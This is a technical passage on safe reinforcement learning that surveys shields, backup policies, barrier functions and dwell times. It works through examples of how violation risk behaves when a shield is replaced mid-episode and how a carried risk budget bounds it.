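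In systems that move continuously, shields often rely on a backup policy, a simple controller that steers the system to a set where it can stay safe indefinitely. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine this with a model learned from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. At each step their shield does the following:

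1. It predicts where the system will be after the learned policy's proposed action and then after further steps under the backup policy, N steps in all, with a region of uncertainty around each prediction.
2. It checks that all these regions lie within the safety limits and that the last one lies inside the safe set.
3. If both checks succeed, it lets the learned policy act. Otherwise it uses the backup policy.

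The safety theorem requires the system to start inside the safe set and the backup policy to keep it there once it arrives. If the check at step t tolerates an error of ε_t, the probability of a violation over the episode is at most the sum of these tolerances. With 1,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the agent stays safe with probability at least 0.90. The theorem for the learned model also requires smooth dynamics, well-calibrated model uncertainty, and predictions that a normal distribution describes well enough.

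In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training, though some occurred earlier, before the model was well calibrated. In the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step and the robot earned only the bonus for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the safe set, both of which they take as given.

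The model changes as data arrive, but the safe set stays fixed, so the agent always has the same destination. An update can still make the check fail in the current state. The shield then uses the backup policy, which, like a stored backup plan, relies on the earlier model being right. The shield would also use this policy for an agent that was already outside that certificate, but without any guarantee that it leads back to the safe set.

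Backup policies can also obstruct the task. A robot whose backup is to brake will stop in front of every obstacle and may never get past it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner to choose the recovery actions instead. The planner searches five steps ahead for the sequence with the best reward, including the learned policy's estimate of later rewards, and considers only states from which the backup policy could still save the agent. If it finds no plan, the backup policy takes over.

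In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode with the planner and 124.1 times with plain braking. In one version of a task with two rotating walls around the goal, the planner raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0, because most agents without it never got past the outer wall. Planning took about 0.4 seconds per step, and the method needs an exact, deterministic model.

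When there are several safe ways back, the planner picks the one that serves the task. An agent faces the same choice after a switch to a new shield. But the planner requires every state in its plan to be recoverable, including the current one. If the current state is uncertified, the search finds no plan, and only the backup policy remains.

### Methods that draw a system back from outside

Barrier functions come closer to what is needed after a switch, because they also prescribe what a system should do when it is outside its region. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, require the controller to choose its input so that

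dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the region, h may fall, but ever more slowly near the boundary. On the boundary it may not fall at all. Outside, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h has to rise. The condition that keeps a system inside therefore also pulls it back. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey, stresses this double effect and prefers functions of this kind to an older type that is not well defined outside the region.

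This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the barrier function may describe only part of the largest winning region. Since h never drops on the way back, the path is safe if every state with h at least as high as its current value is harmless.

The barrier condition may never bring the system all the way back into the region. With α(h) = h and time in seconds, a system that starts at h = −1 may still be at −0.0067 after five seconds, and it may never reach zero. If the controller instead aims for a margin of h ≥ 0.1, by requiring dh/dt ≥ −(h − 0.1), the system crosses the boundary after at most 2.4 seconds. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a similar margin into the region itself. For linear systems, it computes a set that can withstand artificial disturbances, certifies only a scaled-down copy, and treats any state outside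 the copy as the result of a disturbance to correct. The smaller region makes the filter more restrictive in normal operation.

Xu and her co-authors designed the condition to handle disturbances and model errors. If a disturbance shrinks to zero at the boundary, the system still approaches the region. If a small disturbance persists, the system approaches a somewhat larger set and may stay just outside the region. The condition doesn't depend on what displaced the system, so it also works after a switch, provided that the new region has a barrier function and the agent can meet the condition in its current state.

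Weak brakes or motors can make it impossible to steer back into the new winning region. *SAFTER* (2026) points out that when control inputs are limited, satisfying a barrier condition doesn't guarantee that the system can recover later. A car may satisfy the condition now but be unable to brake hard enough a second later. The remedy is again a backup path that stays safe and ends in a set where the system can remain.

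Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery mechanism to the kind of predictive filter they developed earlier. Outside its region, such a filter finds no plan within the limits. A common remedy is to allow violations but penalise them. The filter then always finds a plan, but it is unclear whether the plan leads back to the region. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps of the plan and require its last state to satisfy a barrier condition, which the plan may also violate for a penalty. The total penalty then falls from step to step until it reaches zero, and it is zero exactly when a plan without violations exists.

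This mechanism was meant for unexpected disturbances and for starting points outside the limits, so it comes closest to the situation after a switch. It assumes an exact model and allows violations on the way back. Allowing violations is reasonable for a car that has drifted over a lane marking, but not on the ledge, where the only violation is a fall.

### Gathering data to regain the certificate

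If a state is uncertified because the intervals are too wide, more data could restore the certificate without the agent moving. Collecting more data is routine in training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop that trains a model on the data so far, trains a safety filter on simulated runs until it passes an evaluation, and then trains the agent behind that filter. An agent in the middle of a task, however, has to take risks to collect the data.

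The earlier action slipped 6 times in 100 tries, and every slip is a violation. At the same observed rate, the agent would need 1,656 tries in total, including about 99 slips, to bring the upper Hoeffding bound down to 0.10. Even an action that has never slipped needs 265 tries to reach that bound. A tighter calculation for the upper bound alone needs only 44, because an action with a slip rate of 0.10 has less than a 1 per cent chance of 44 tries without a slip. But even if the true rate is 0.02, that chance is only 41 per cent, so an agent that can't survive a failure can't rely on repeating the dangerous action to recover.

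The agent risks less when it can get data without taking that action. A robot can test its brakes on level ground before it goes down an icy slope, if its model assumes the same friction in both places. The drone can measure the wind from the yard. Other agents may also report what happened to them.

Waiting for measurements still adds risk, up to 0.058 for ten steps of hovering. In the long episode, where flying at once has a risk of 0.15, waiting is safer only if the measurements lower the bound for the flight below about 0.097. If they lower it to 0.099, the yard meets the threshold of 0.10 and is certified again, but the drone's total risk is 0.058 + 0.942 × 0.099 = 0.151, slightly more than if it had flown into the hangar at once.

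## Limiting repeated switches with dwell times and margins

A system that keeps recomputing its shield can switch many times in one episode, and it may return to a shield it has already replaced. The new shield doesn't cover the ledge and the old one doesn't cover the corridor, so the agent is uncertified in both places if it switches to the new shield on the ledge and back to the old one in the corridor.

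Suppose the system installs the new shield while the agent is on the ledge. The agent continues, because that is the least dangerous action, and reaches the corridor. The system then switches back to the old shield, which gives the careful walk and the shortcut the same risk of 0.15. If the agent takes the shortcut, its whole route has a risk of 0.2775 under the old model and 0.154 under the new one. Retreating would have been safer under both models, with risks of 0.08 and 0.14 respectively.

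The membership test before each switch would prevent this, but not every kind of alternation. For example, a drone may be halfway between two landing pads, each two steps away, with a crash risk of at most 0.02 for every step in the air. After each step, the system installs a new shield based on the latest wind reading. Under one shield, the west pad is safe and landing on the east pad has a risk of 0.5. Under the next, the reverse is true. Every shield covers the drone's state, because the safe pad is never more than three steps away and 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059 is below θ = 0.10. But a drone that always heads for the currently safe pad flies one step west, then one step east, and never lands. After 20 steps in the air, its crash risk can reach 0.33, compared with at most 0.04 for flying straight to the first pad.

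If every shield had to stay active for at least three steps, the drone would land before the next switch.

### Dwell time in switched control

Control engineers use a dwell time, a minimum time between switches, for systems that switch between several controllers, or modes. Badly timed switches can make such a system diverge even if each mode on its own would bring it to rest.

The analysis relies on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting point, much like the energy of a pendulum that friction is slowing down. Each mode p has its own function E_p, with two properties. While mode p is active, E_p shrinks at least by the factor e^(−λ) per step. And in any state, the functions of two modes differ at most by a factor μ, so a switch can raise the relevant value by that factor. After t steps with N switches,

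E ≤ μ^N · e^(−λt) · (initial value of E)

If the switches are τ steps apart, each period multiplies the bound by μ · e^(−λτ), which is below 1 if τ is greater than ln μ / λ. With μ = 3 and λ = 0.2 per step, this threshold is 5.49, so the dwell time has to be at least 6 steps. With a dwell time of 6 steps, the bound falls to 0.36 of its initial value over 60 steps. With 5 steps, it rises to 3.3 times its initial value over the same 60 steps.

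The switches only have to be rare on average, as Hespanha and Morse (1999) showed in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. Their condition allows at most N₀ + T/τ switches in any interval of length T, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, permits short bursts of switches. In *Minimum Average Dwell-Time Computations via Continuous Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions*, Andersen and Hafstein (2026) require τ to exceed ln μ / λ, a condition they adapt from a theorem in Daniel Liberzon's 2003 textbook.

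The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the number it gives depends on the choice of Lyapunov functions. Andersen and Hafstein searched for good functions in 6,175 combinations of two to four simple linear systems. For more than 1,200 of these, they found a single function that decreases in every mode. In those cases μ is 1, and the system is stable however often it switches.

An average dwell time is a weaker restriction than a fixed one, so a value that ensures stability as a fixed dwell time may not do so as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, construct a system that is stable if consecutive switches are at least a certain time apart, but not if they are only that far apart on average.

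### Why stability is not enough for safety

A stable system eventually settles, but it may break its limits on the way. *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers, 2017) gives an example in which the state is a single number. Mode 1 multiplies it by −2, mode 2 multiplies it by 0.25, and mode 1 may not run twice in a row. Every doubling is followed by a quartering, so the state goes to zero. But if the limits are −1 and 1, a state of 0.8 is safe only if mode 2 comes next, because mode 1 would take it to −1.6.

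Athanasopoulos and colleagues prove that stable systems of this type may have no single set that the state never leaves. These systems do always have a collection of sets, one for each position in the switching pattern. In the example, the state must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 when it could double next, and between −1 and 1 when it must be quartered next. Whether a state is safe can therefore depend on how recently the system switched.

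The Lyapunov functions also yield a condition for safety. Suppose E is at most c just before a switch. Just after it, E can be as high as μc, and from there it falls. So the system stays safe if two conditions hold:

- in every mode, all states with E up to μc are safe
- the dwell time is at least ln μ / λ, so that E is back at c or below before the next switch

With μ = 3, if all states with E up to 1 are safe, the system may switch only when E is at most 1/3. Six steps after the switch, E is at most 0.30, so the system may switch again.

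An average dwell time makes the first condition much stricter. A burst of N₀ switches can multiply E by μ^N₀, so with μ = 3 and N₀ = 3, all states with E up to 27c have to be safe. Hernandez Vicente and Trodden describe a related method from earlier work that intersects the level sets of the modes' Lyapunov functions so that the system keeps satisfying its constraints through a switch.

### Safe sets under a dwell time

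Dehghan, Ong and Chen (2011), in *Discrete-time switched linear system with constraints*, compute the safe states directly. They look for a set of states to which the system has always returned by the time it may switch again. For a dwell time of τ steps, they prove that it is enough to check stays of τ to 2τ − 1 steps in every mode, because any longer stay can be divided into blocks of these lengths. With τ = 3, for example, a stay of 10 steps can be divided into blocks of 3, 3 and 4.

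They then add the constraints. The system satisfies them at all times if and only if it also satisfies them during the first τ − 1 steps after a switch, starting from any state in the set. The state may leave the set during those steps. In one of their examples with τ = 2, it is outside the set after one step and back inside after two. *Characterization and computation of robust invariant sets for switching systems*, by the same researchers, allows for disturbances.

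An agent under a shield can choose its actions but usually doesn't decide when a new shield arrives. Danielson, Bridgeman and Di Cairano (2018), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Constraint Satisfaction in Switched Systems*, study this situation for controllers. For each mode i, they look for a set C_i in which the controller can keep the system during that mode. After a switch from i to j, the controller must also be able to steer the system from anywhere in C_i into C_j within the dwell time of j, without violating j's constraints.

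They prove that a controller can satisfy the constraints under every permitted sequence of switches if and only if the system starts in such a set or can reach it within the remaining dwell time. Their algorithm finds the largest sets by starting with all states that satisfy the constraints and repeatedly removing those that lack one of the two properties. If no states are left, the restrictions on switching are too weak for any guarantee.

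No controller can guarantee that the constraints hold if the system can switch directly between two modes whose constraints have no state in common. Danielson and colleagues give the example of a car with one mode for keeping to the right lane and another for the left. The car can't be in both lanes at once, so they add a transition mode that permits both lanes and lasts at least 2.4 seconds. In their simulation, the controller built on these sets kept the car within its limits, while a standard controller without them did not.

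On the ledge, the intersected shield could serve a similar purpose to the transition mode, since it covers both regions.

This theorem assumes the controller's input fully determines the next state. *Constraint Enforcement via Tube-Based MPC Exploiting Switching Restrictions* (Lavaei, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to linear systems with bounded disturbances.

Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, use margins to guarantee a dwell time rather than setting one directly. They cover a complicated safe region with several barrier functions, each valid in part of it. The controller switches only in states where the current and next functions are both valid, and only when the current barrier condition leaves it slack of at most η_l and the next one leaves it at least η_h, which is larger. The slack changes with the state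 at a rate of at most L, so the system has to travel a distance of at least (η_h − η_l)/L before it can switch again. With η_h = 0.5, η_l = 0.1 and L = 2, that distance is 0.2, which takes at least 0.2 seconds at a top speed of 1 per second. Jiang and Clark prove that the system never leaves the combined region under this rule, provided that every state in the region has a valid function with some slack.

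Both functions must be valid at a switch. According to *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (2025), a proof that uses a separate barrier function for each mode has to establish safety at the switching instants as well as within each mode.

All these results concern whether a system is certain to stay safe. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Jagtap and Zamani, 2021) is closer to a shield with a threshold, because it uses barrier functions to bound the probability that a randomly disturbed switched system violates its specification within a limited time.

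### What carries over to shields

A shield's violation probability V resembles E in that low values are good and a switch can make it jump. On the ledge, it rises from 0.08 to 0.1164, a factor of 1.46. But E decays between switches and V does not. If V covers the rest of the episode and the agent always takes the safest action, the average of V after the next step, under the worst-case model, equals V now. For example, after retreating under the old model, V is 1 with probability 0.08 and 0 with probability 0.92, which averages 0.08. So the decay rate λ is 0, and no waiting time makes up for the jump. For a threshold shield, the formula ln μ / λ is therefore only an analogy, and the designer can't use it to calculate a dwell time.

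The results about safe sets transfer better, at least to shields for sure safety. Half of the theorem by Danielson and colleagues, that starting in the right sets is enough, also holds in a finite model with random outcomes. Their proof still works if the controller counts an action as leading into a set only when all its possible outcomes lie there. This is useful when two shields have different lists of unsafe states. With identical lists and correct transition graphs, the membership test is already enough, however often the system switches.

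With a threshold, a dwell time serves only to let the agent finish a manoeuvre under the shield that started it. A sensible length is the number of steps the agent needs to reach a state that both shields cover, which is two on the ledge. If the new shield stays active that long, the agent continues, walks carefully through the corridor and has a total risk of 0.1164 instead of 0.154. In larger environments, the designer can calculate the chance of reaching such a state within d steps as a reach-avoid problem and choose d so that this chance is high. This design rule does not guarantee safety, since none of the theorems above covers a threshold shield whose model changes as it learns.

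### An estimate that hovers around the threshold

Small fluctuations in an estimate can make the system alternate between shields even in an environment that doesn't change. Suppose the old shield covers the agent's state throughout the episode, while the new shield's V alternates between 0.098 and 0.103 from one step to the next, around the threshold θ = 0.10. The system installs the new shield whenever it covers the state and returns to the old one whenever it doesn't. V can fluctuate like this if the system recomputes its intervals from scratch with each batch of data, or if the agent moves between two neighbouring states. If the system intersected successive intervals and the agent stayed in one state, V could not rise again.

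The system can limit repeated switches in three ways. A dwell time d sets the minimum number of steps between switches. With a margin m, the system installs the new shield only when V is at most θ − m and withdraws it only when V is above θ + m. A cap sets the maximum number of switches per episode. The table shows the effect of each limit on its own in a 200-step episode that begins with the old shield and an estimate of 0.098.

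| Limit | Switches | Shield in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | alternates at every step |
| Dwell time of 20 steps | 10 | alternates every 21 steps |
| Margin of 0.002 | 200 | alternates at every step |
| Margin of 0.005 | 0 | old shield throughout |
| Cap of 3 switches | 3 | new shield from the third step on |

The larger margin works because the estimate never falls to 0.095 or rises above 0.105. The smaller one fails because the gap between its limits, 0.098 and 0.102, is narrower than the estimate's fluctuation. If V changes by at most δ per step, a newly installed shield stays active for at least 2m/δ steps. With m = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, that is 10 steps. This bound follows from the definition, so it holds for any shield.

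Hespanha and Morse prove a similar result for a supervisor that chooses between n controllers, each designed for a different model of the process. The supervisor scores each model's prediction errors and switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest. The average dwell time is then at least ln(1 + h)/(2λn), where λ here is the rate at which the supervisor discounts old errors. With two controllers and λ = 0.05, this lower bound is 2.0 time units for h = 0.5 and 3.5 for h = 1. Their margin applies to prediction errors, not violation probabilities, so using the formula for a shield would again be an analogy.

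The drawback of a margin is that an active new shield stays active until V exceeds 0.105. If 0.10 is a hard limit, the designer can lower both bounds, installing the shield at 0.09 or below and withdrawing it above 0.10. In the example, the system would then withdraw an active new shield once and never reinstall it.

The dwell time reduces the number of switches but keeps the new shield active through steps where V is 0.103. The cap performs worst here. The system uses all three switches in the first three steps, and the new shield stays only because the cap is odd; with a cap of 4, the old shield would have stayed. A cap therefore needs a rule for which shield to keep when the switches run out. Its main use is to limit the risk over the whole episode, since each switch can give the agent a fresh allowance of θ.

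### When to override the dwell time

Suppose the system has just returned to the old shield with a dwell time of 20 steps. Three steps later, the agent observes a transition that the old model excluded. The old certificate no longer holds, but the dwell time would keep the shield active for another 17 steps. If the real risk is 0.02 per step instead of the 0.002 assumed in the shield's design, the agent's risk over those 17 steps is 0.29 instead of 0.03.

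Hespanha and Morse warn of the same problem in control. A supervisor with a fixed dwell time must keep a bad controller until that time is up, and by then the state of a nonlinear system may have grown without bound. Designers of supervisors for nonlinear systems have therefore mostly relied on a margin instead. *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) combines a minimum time in a stable mode with a maximum time in an unstable one. A refuted shield resembles an unstable mode, and its maximum time should be zero.

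The following procedure combines the limits for two stored shields:

```
LIMIT THE SWITCHES
at every step, before the agent acts in state s:
    if an observation refutes the active shield:
        discard it for the rest of the episode
        install the other shield if it covers s and nothing has refuted it;
        otherwise take the least dangerous action
    else if the cap still allows a switch and nothing has refuted the other shield:
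        if V_active(s) > θ + m and V_other(s) ≤ θ − m:
            install the other shield, even during the dwell time
        else if the old shield is active and V_new(s) ≤ θ − m
                and d steps have passed since the last switch:
            install the new shield
```

"Refutes" here covers the other grounds for dropping a shield as well, such as a changed environment or a newly listed hazard.

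The procedure also ignores the dwell time when the agent has left the active shield's region and the other shield covers its state. If the agent is in the corridor and the old shield is active, waiting would leave the agent uncertified even though the new shield could take over at once. These early switches can repeat if the agent keeps moving between the two regions, so they count towards the cap. Switches after a refutation don't need to count, because a discarded shield never comes back. With two stored shields, there can be only one such switch per episode.

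## What can still be guaranteed for the whole episode

Limits on switching reduce how often the shield changes, but an operator usually wants a guarantee for the whole episode, such as "the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.10". Under sure safety, such a guarantee holds through any number of switches if a few conditions are met. With a threshold, those conditions are not enough, because each new shield can allow the agent more risk on top of what it has already taken.

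### Sure safety under any number of switches

A shield is sound if its model includes every transition that can really happen and its list of unsafe states includes every state that really is unsafe. Suppose all the shields are sound, the episode begins inside the first shield's winning region, and the system switches to a new shield only when the agent's current state is inside that shield's winning region. Then the agent never reaches an unsafe state, however often the system switches.

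The proof extends the induction for a single shield. While a sound shield is active, the agent stays in that shield's region. When the system installs a new shield, the installation rule ensures that the current state is in the new region, so the same argument applies from there. No region contains an unsafe state, so the agent never enters an unsafe state.

The proof doesn't depend on when or why the system switches, so the timing can depend on the data, the agent's behaviour or even somebody who wants to cause an accident. But the regions must cover the rest of the episode.

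If the system has to install a shield whose region doesn't contain the current state, the proof doesn't cover the episode again until the agent recovers. The guarantee is also only probabilistic when the transition graphs are learned. If the system uses five graphs, and each has at most a 0.01 chance of missing a real transition, the episode is safe with probability at least 0.95.

### Why the same test fails with a threshold

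The corresponding rule for a probabilistic shield is to install it only if V(s) ≤ θ. An example from Heck and colleagues shows why this rule is too weak. The threshold is 0.5, and the agent starts in a hall with one action, which leads to a left room or a right room with probability 0.5 each. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, which always leads to an unsafe state.

An agent that takes the fatal action in one room and the safe action in the other has a violation probability of 0.5, which is acceptable. If it takes the fatal action in both rooms, the probability is 1.

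Now suppose one shield permits the fatal action only in the left room and another permits it only in the right room. Either shield keeps the risk at 0.5 if it stays in place for the whole episode. However, the system always installs the shield that permits the fatal action in the room where the agent has arrived. Every switch passes the membership test, because both rooms have a safe action and V is therefore 0. Yet an agent that takes the fatal action whenever it can is certain to reach an unsafe state.

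A shield can check sure safety along the run it is monitoring, because sure safety requires each run to be safe. A probability bound applies to all possible runs together, so whether the agent may take a fatal action in one branch depends on what it would have done in other branches, which the shield can't observe.

### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues use the two rooms to prove a limit on probabilistic shields in general, including shields that remember the whole history. They ask for two properties:

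- Strong safety: whatever the agent tries to do, its violation probability behind the shield is at most θ.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's policy already meets the threshold, the shield never interferes with it.

When θ is 0, the shield for sure safety has both properties. For every θ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both. In the two rooms, a fully permissive shield must allow the fatal action on the left, because an agent that takes it there but is careful on the right is safe enough. It must allow the fatal action on the right for the same reason. The shield therefore lets an agent take the fatal action in both rooms, and that agent dies with probability 1.

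So a designer has to give up part of one property. The paper's optimistic shield stays fully permissive. It tracks incurred risk, a running sum over the steps so far. Each step adds the probability of reaching that step times the extra risk of the agent's choice compared with the safest one. When the sum would exceed θ − V(initial state), the shield allows only the safest actions.

Under the new model, the agent on the ledge reaches the corridor with probability 0.94. Taking the shortcut from there adds 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 to the risk, which is 0.94 × 0.04 = 0.0376 when measured from the ledge. Since V(L) = 0.1164, continuing and then taking the shortcut has a total risk of 0.154. With a threshold of 0.12, the optimistic shield would have an allowance of 0.0036, so it would block the shortcut.

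This shield fails in the two-room example. The fatal action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the risk in either room, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it in both. The paper's pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room and blocks the fatal action everywhere. It always meets the threshold, but in the experiments it was hardly more permissive than a shield that requires certain safety.

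### Updating between episodes and updating at every step

Heck and colleagues build a less restrictive safe shield from experience. The first shield permits only the safest actions. The method then considers the agent's blocked choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. It permits a choice only if the worst possible agent under the resulting shield would still have a violation probability of at most θ.

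If these additions happen only between episodes, every episode is safe, because a single safe shield is in place throughout. In the two-room example, the agent might first enter the left room and propose the fatal action. The shield blocks the action for that episode and permits it in that room from the next episode on. A later request to permit the fatal action in the right room fails the check, since the total would be 1.

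In the tests, the method restricted the agent only a little. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479, and a shield with an additive tolerance allowed all of its actions. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield that grew between episodes reduced this probability to 0.047 and allowed 83.9 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 77.1 per cent under a shield for sure safety.

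Heck and colleagues prove that making the additions at every step, instead of waiting for the next episode, can break the guarantee even though every shield involved is safe. The table shows an example in which the agent proposes the fatal action in both rooms and the initial shield permits only the safe actions.

| Room the agent reaches | Choice added on arrival | Worst case if the enlarged shield applied to all runs | What happens |
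|---|---|---|---|
| Left (probability 0.5) | fatal action on the left | 0.5, so the check succeeds | violation |
| Right (probability 0.5) | fatal action on the right | 0.5, so the check succeeds | violation |

The check compares the enlarged shield with the threshold as if that shield had been in place in every run. But runs that go left end up with a different shield from runs that go right, and no single shield permits everything the agent does across all runs. As a result, the probability that was supposed to be at most 0.5 is 1.

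In this example, the model is exactly known and never changes, and the shield only grows, so no state loses its certificate. Bad data therefore doesn't cause the failure. The same failure arises after a switch to a newly learned shield if the run so far determines which shield the agent gets. The designer can avoid it by treating the shields and the switching rule as one large shield and checking that shield against the threshold before the episode. If the system has yet to learn some of the models, the designer can't do this check in advance and needs another way to carry information from one shield to the next.

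### A fresh threshold resets the risk

In the ledge example, the total reaches 0.154 because the new shield applies the full θ = 0.10 again in the corridor, even though the agent already took some risk on the way.

Even without a switch, an ordinary threshold shield can let risk accumulate over an episode. Suppose every state offers an action that has a 0.10 chance of an immediate violation and otherwise leads to a state where the agent could stay permanently safe. If the shield permits that action each time and the agent takes it for ten steps, the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

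A better shield would keep its own total risk at 0.10 after its installation, but the total for the episode still grows if every new shield starts with a full allowance. An agent that uses up an allowance of 0.10 after each of five switches has a total risk of 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 0.47 if it also used one up before the first switch. A cap on the number of switches limits this growth, but each new shield would still start with a full allowance.

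### A budget that the agent carries

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem for a single shield by attaching a number to the agent's state, which they call a safety level. It serves as a risk budget b. The budget starts at θ. With every action a, the agent also chooses a budget b(s′) for each possible next state s′, under two conditions:

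- b(s′) ≥ V(s′), so the agent can always afford the safest way on from the state it reaches.
- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b, so the new budgets are, on average, no larger than the current one.

In an unsafe state, V and the budget are both 1. These conditions guarantee that at most a share θ of all runs contain a violation, because the average budget never rises above θ and every run with a violation ends with a budget of 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this for their shield. They also show that if V is exact, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the threshold.

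This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent must divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. In the hall, it has 0.5 to distribute. If it assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right room, it may take the fatal action only on the left. If it assigns 0.5 to each, it may toss a coin in either room and take the fatal action on heads. The budget records what the agent decided for the room it didn't enter, which a shield can't otherwise determine from a single run.

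The calculation needs an upper bound on V. Standard value iteration approaches V from below, so stopping it early underestimates V. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also produces upper bounds. They tested the shield in six environments with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, including a Pac-Man game whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The agents stayed within the threshold throughout training, but they learned much more slowly where the safe route was hard to find, as in a grid where the direct path to the goal leads through lava.

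All of this assumes that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known. As a future extension, the paper suggests re-estimating them and changing the shield to match, but it doesn't analyse this idea.

### Carrying the budget through a switch

When a set of models replaces the known model, the second condition must hold for every P in the set. After a switch, the new V(s) may be higher than the remaining budget, in which case even the safest action would exceed the budget. The system then has to raise the budget to V(s), and the amount it adds is the excess.

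```
CARRY THE BUDGET
at the start of the episode: b ← θ
at every step, in state s:
    if a new shield is ready and V_new(s) ≤ b:
        install it and leave b unchanged
    else if the old shield is no longer usable:
        excess ← V_new(s) − b
        install the new shield and set b ← V_new(s)
    choose an action a and budgets b(s′) ≥ V(s′) such that
        Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b for every P in the active model set
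    take a, observe the next state s′ and set b ← b(s′)
```

A suitable choice always exists, because the safest action with b(s′) = V(s′) satisfies both conditions. Here too, the values V must cover the rest of the episode.

Suppose the agent is on the ledge with its full budget of 0.10 when the new shield arrives, and the system has overwritten the old one. The new V(L) is 0.1164, which exceeds the budget by 0.0164. If the agent continues, it falls with probability 0.06, and a fall has a budget of 1. The budget for the corridor can be at most (0.1164 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.06, which covers the careful walk (0.06) but not the shortcut (0.10). The total risk stays at 0.1164.

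The remaining budget also changes the membership test. If the agent has 0.03 left and the new V(s) is 0.07, the state is in the new winning region, but switching to the new shield from it would exceed that budget by 0.04.

### A bound for the whole episode

The argument for a single shield extends to switches. The following bound is a new derivation, not a result from the literature. Let e_j be the excess at the j-th switch, or 0 if there is none. Let δ_j be the probability that the j-th model set misses the true environment, with the first set as number 0. Then

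P(violation) ≤ θ + E[Σ e_j] + Σ δ_j

where E is the average over episodes in the true environment.

The proof tracks the budget until the episode ends or the system installs a model set that misses the true environment, whichever comes first. Until then, an ordinary step doesn't raise the budget on average, and a switch raises it by the excess, so the average budget at the stopping point is at most θ + E[Σ e_j]. Every run that has reached an unsafe state by then has a budget of 1, so the probability of such a run is at most the average budget. The remaining runs, in which the system installed a wrong set, have probability at most Σ δ_j, and the bound counts all of them as violations.

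If the agent always starts on the ledge, the switch comes before its first step in one episode in five, and each of the two model sets has an error probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.0164 + 0.02 ≈ 0.123. If the switch comes in every episode, the bound is 0.136.

When the agent explores at random or uses the tolerance κ, and its action needs more than the remaining budget, the shortfall also counts as an excess in the sum.

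The system can often avoid an excess altogether:

- It can switch only where V_new(s) ≤ b and otherwise keep the old shield. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the rule for sure safety. With five switches and six model sets at 0.01 each, the bound is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, however the agent behaves within its budget.
- It can intersect each new model set with the previous ones. V(s) then never rises at a switch, so it stays within the budget. If the intervals form confidence sequences with a total error probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.11 for any number of switches.

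This bound depends on two assumptions. The δ_j must cover every set the system computes and might install, because a system that chooses among candidates may install a wrong one with a higher probability than any single candidate's δ_j. The environment must also stay the same during the episode, and an operator who expects it to change has to add the probability of a change to the bound.

The bound applies to episodes in general, as in the δ/q argument for keeping the old shield, but not to a particular episode in which an observation has refuted a model set.

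### Updates that never lose a state

Some shields learn during the episode and avoid the excess by design. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a controller whose rules contain bounds on unknown quantities, and proves it safe in advance for all values of those bounds. The system fills in their values while it runs. The proofs use a logic for systems that combine a computer program with continuous motion.

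Their first example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. Its actual acceleration is the commanded acceleration times an unknown gain, plus an unknown offset. The system uses noisy measurements to compute a lower bound on the gain and an upper bound on the offset, which together give a guaranteed braking rate. If this rate is 0.5 m/s², a train at 20 m/s needs 400 metres to stop. If better bounds raise it to 0.8 m/s², the train needs only 250 metres and can brake later.

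If the rate then fell back to 0.5 while the train was 300 metres from the stopping point, the state would lose its certificate. To prevent this, the algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one, which has the same effect as intersecting the intervals. The expert must also prove that tighter bounds never turn a certified state into an uncertified one.

In a harder version of the problem, the slope of the track is unknown. A measurement gives little information about the slope a kilometre further on, so the system's bound on the slope has to loosen as the train moves away from where it was measured. The shield still always covers the train's state, because the model for which the expert proves safety includes this loosening.

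Feng and colleagues also use a budget, but theirs limits the total probability that any updated bound is wrong. Each update has a small probability of error, which the system subtracts from a total fixed at the start, typically a value like 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁸ per update, that total allows 100 updates. When the remainder is too small for another update, the system skips it and keeps its current bounds. They prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the total, however long the run is. In the episode bound, θ and the excess are both 0, and only the sum of the δ_j remains.

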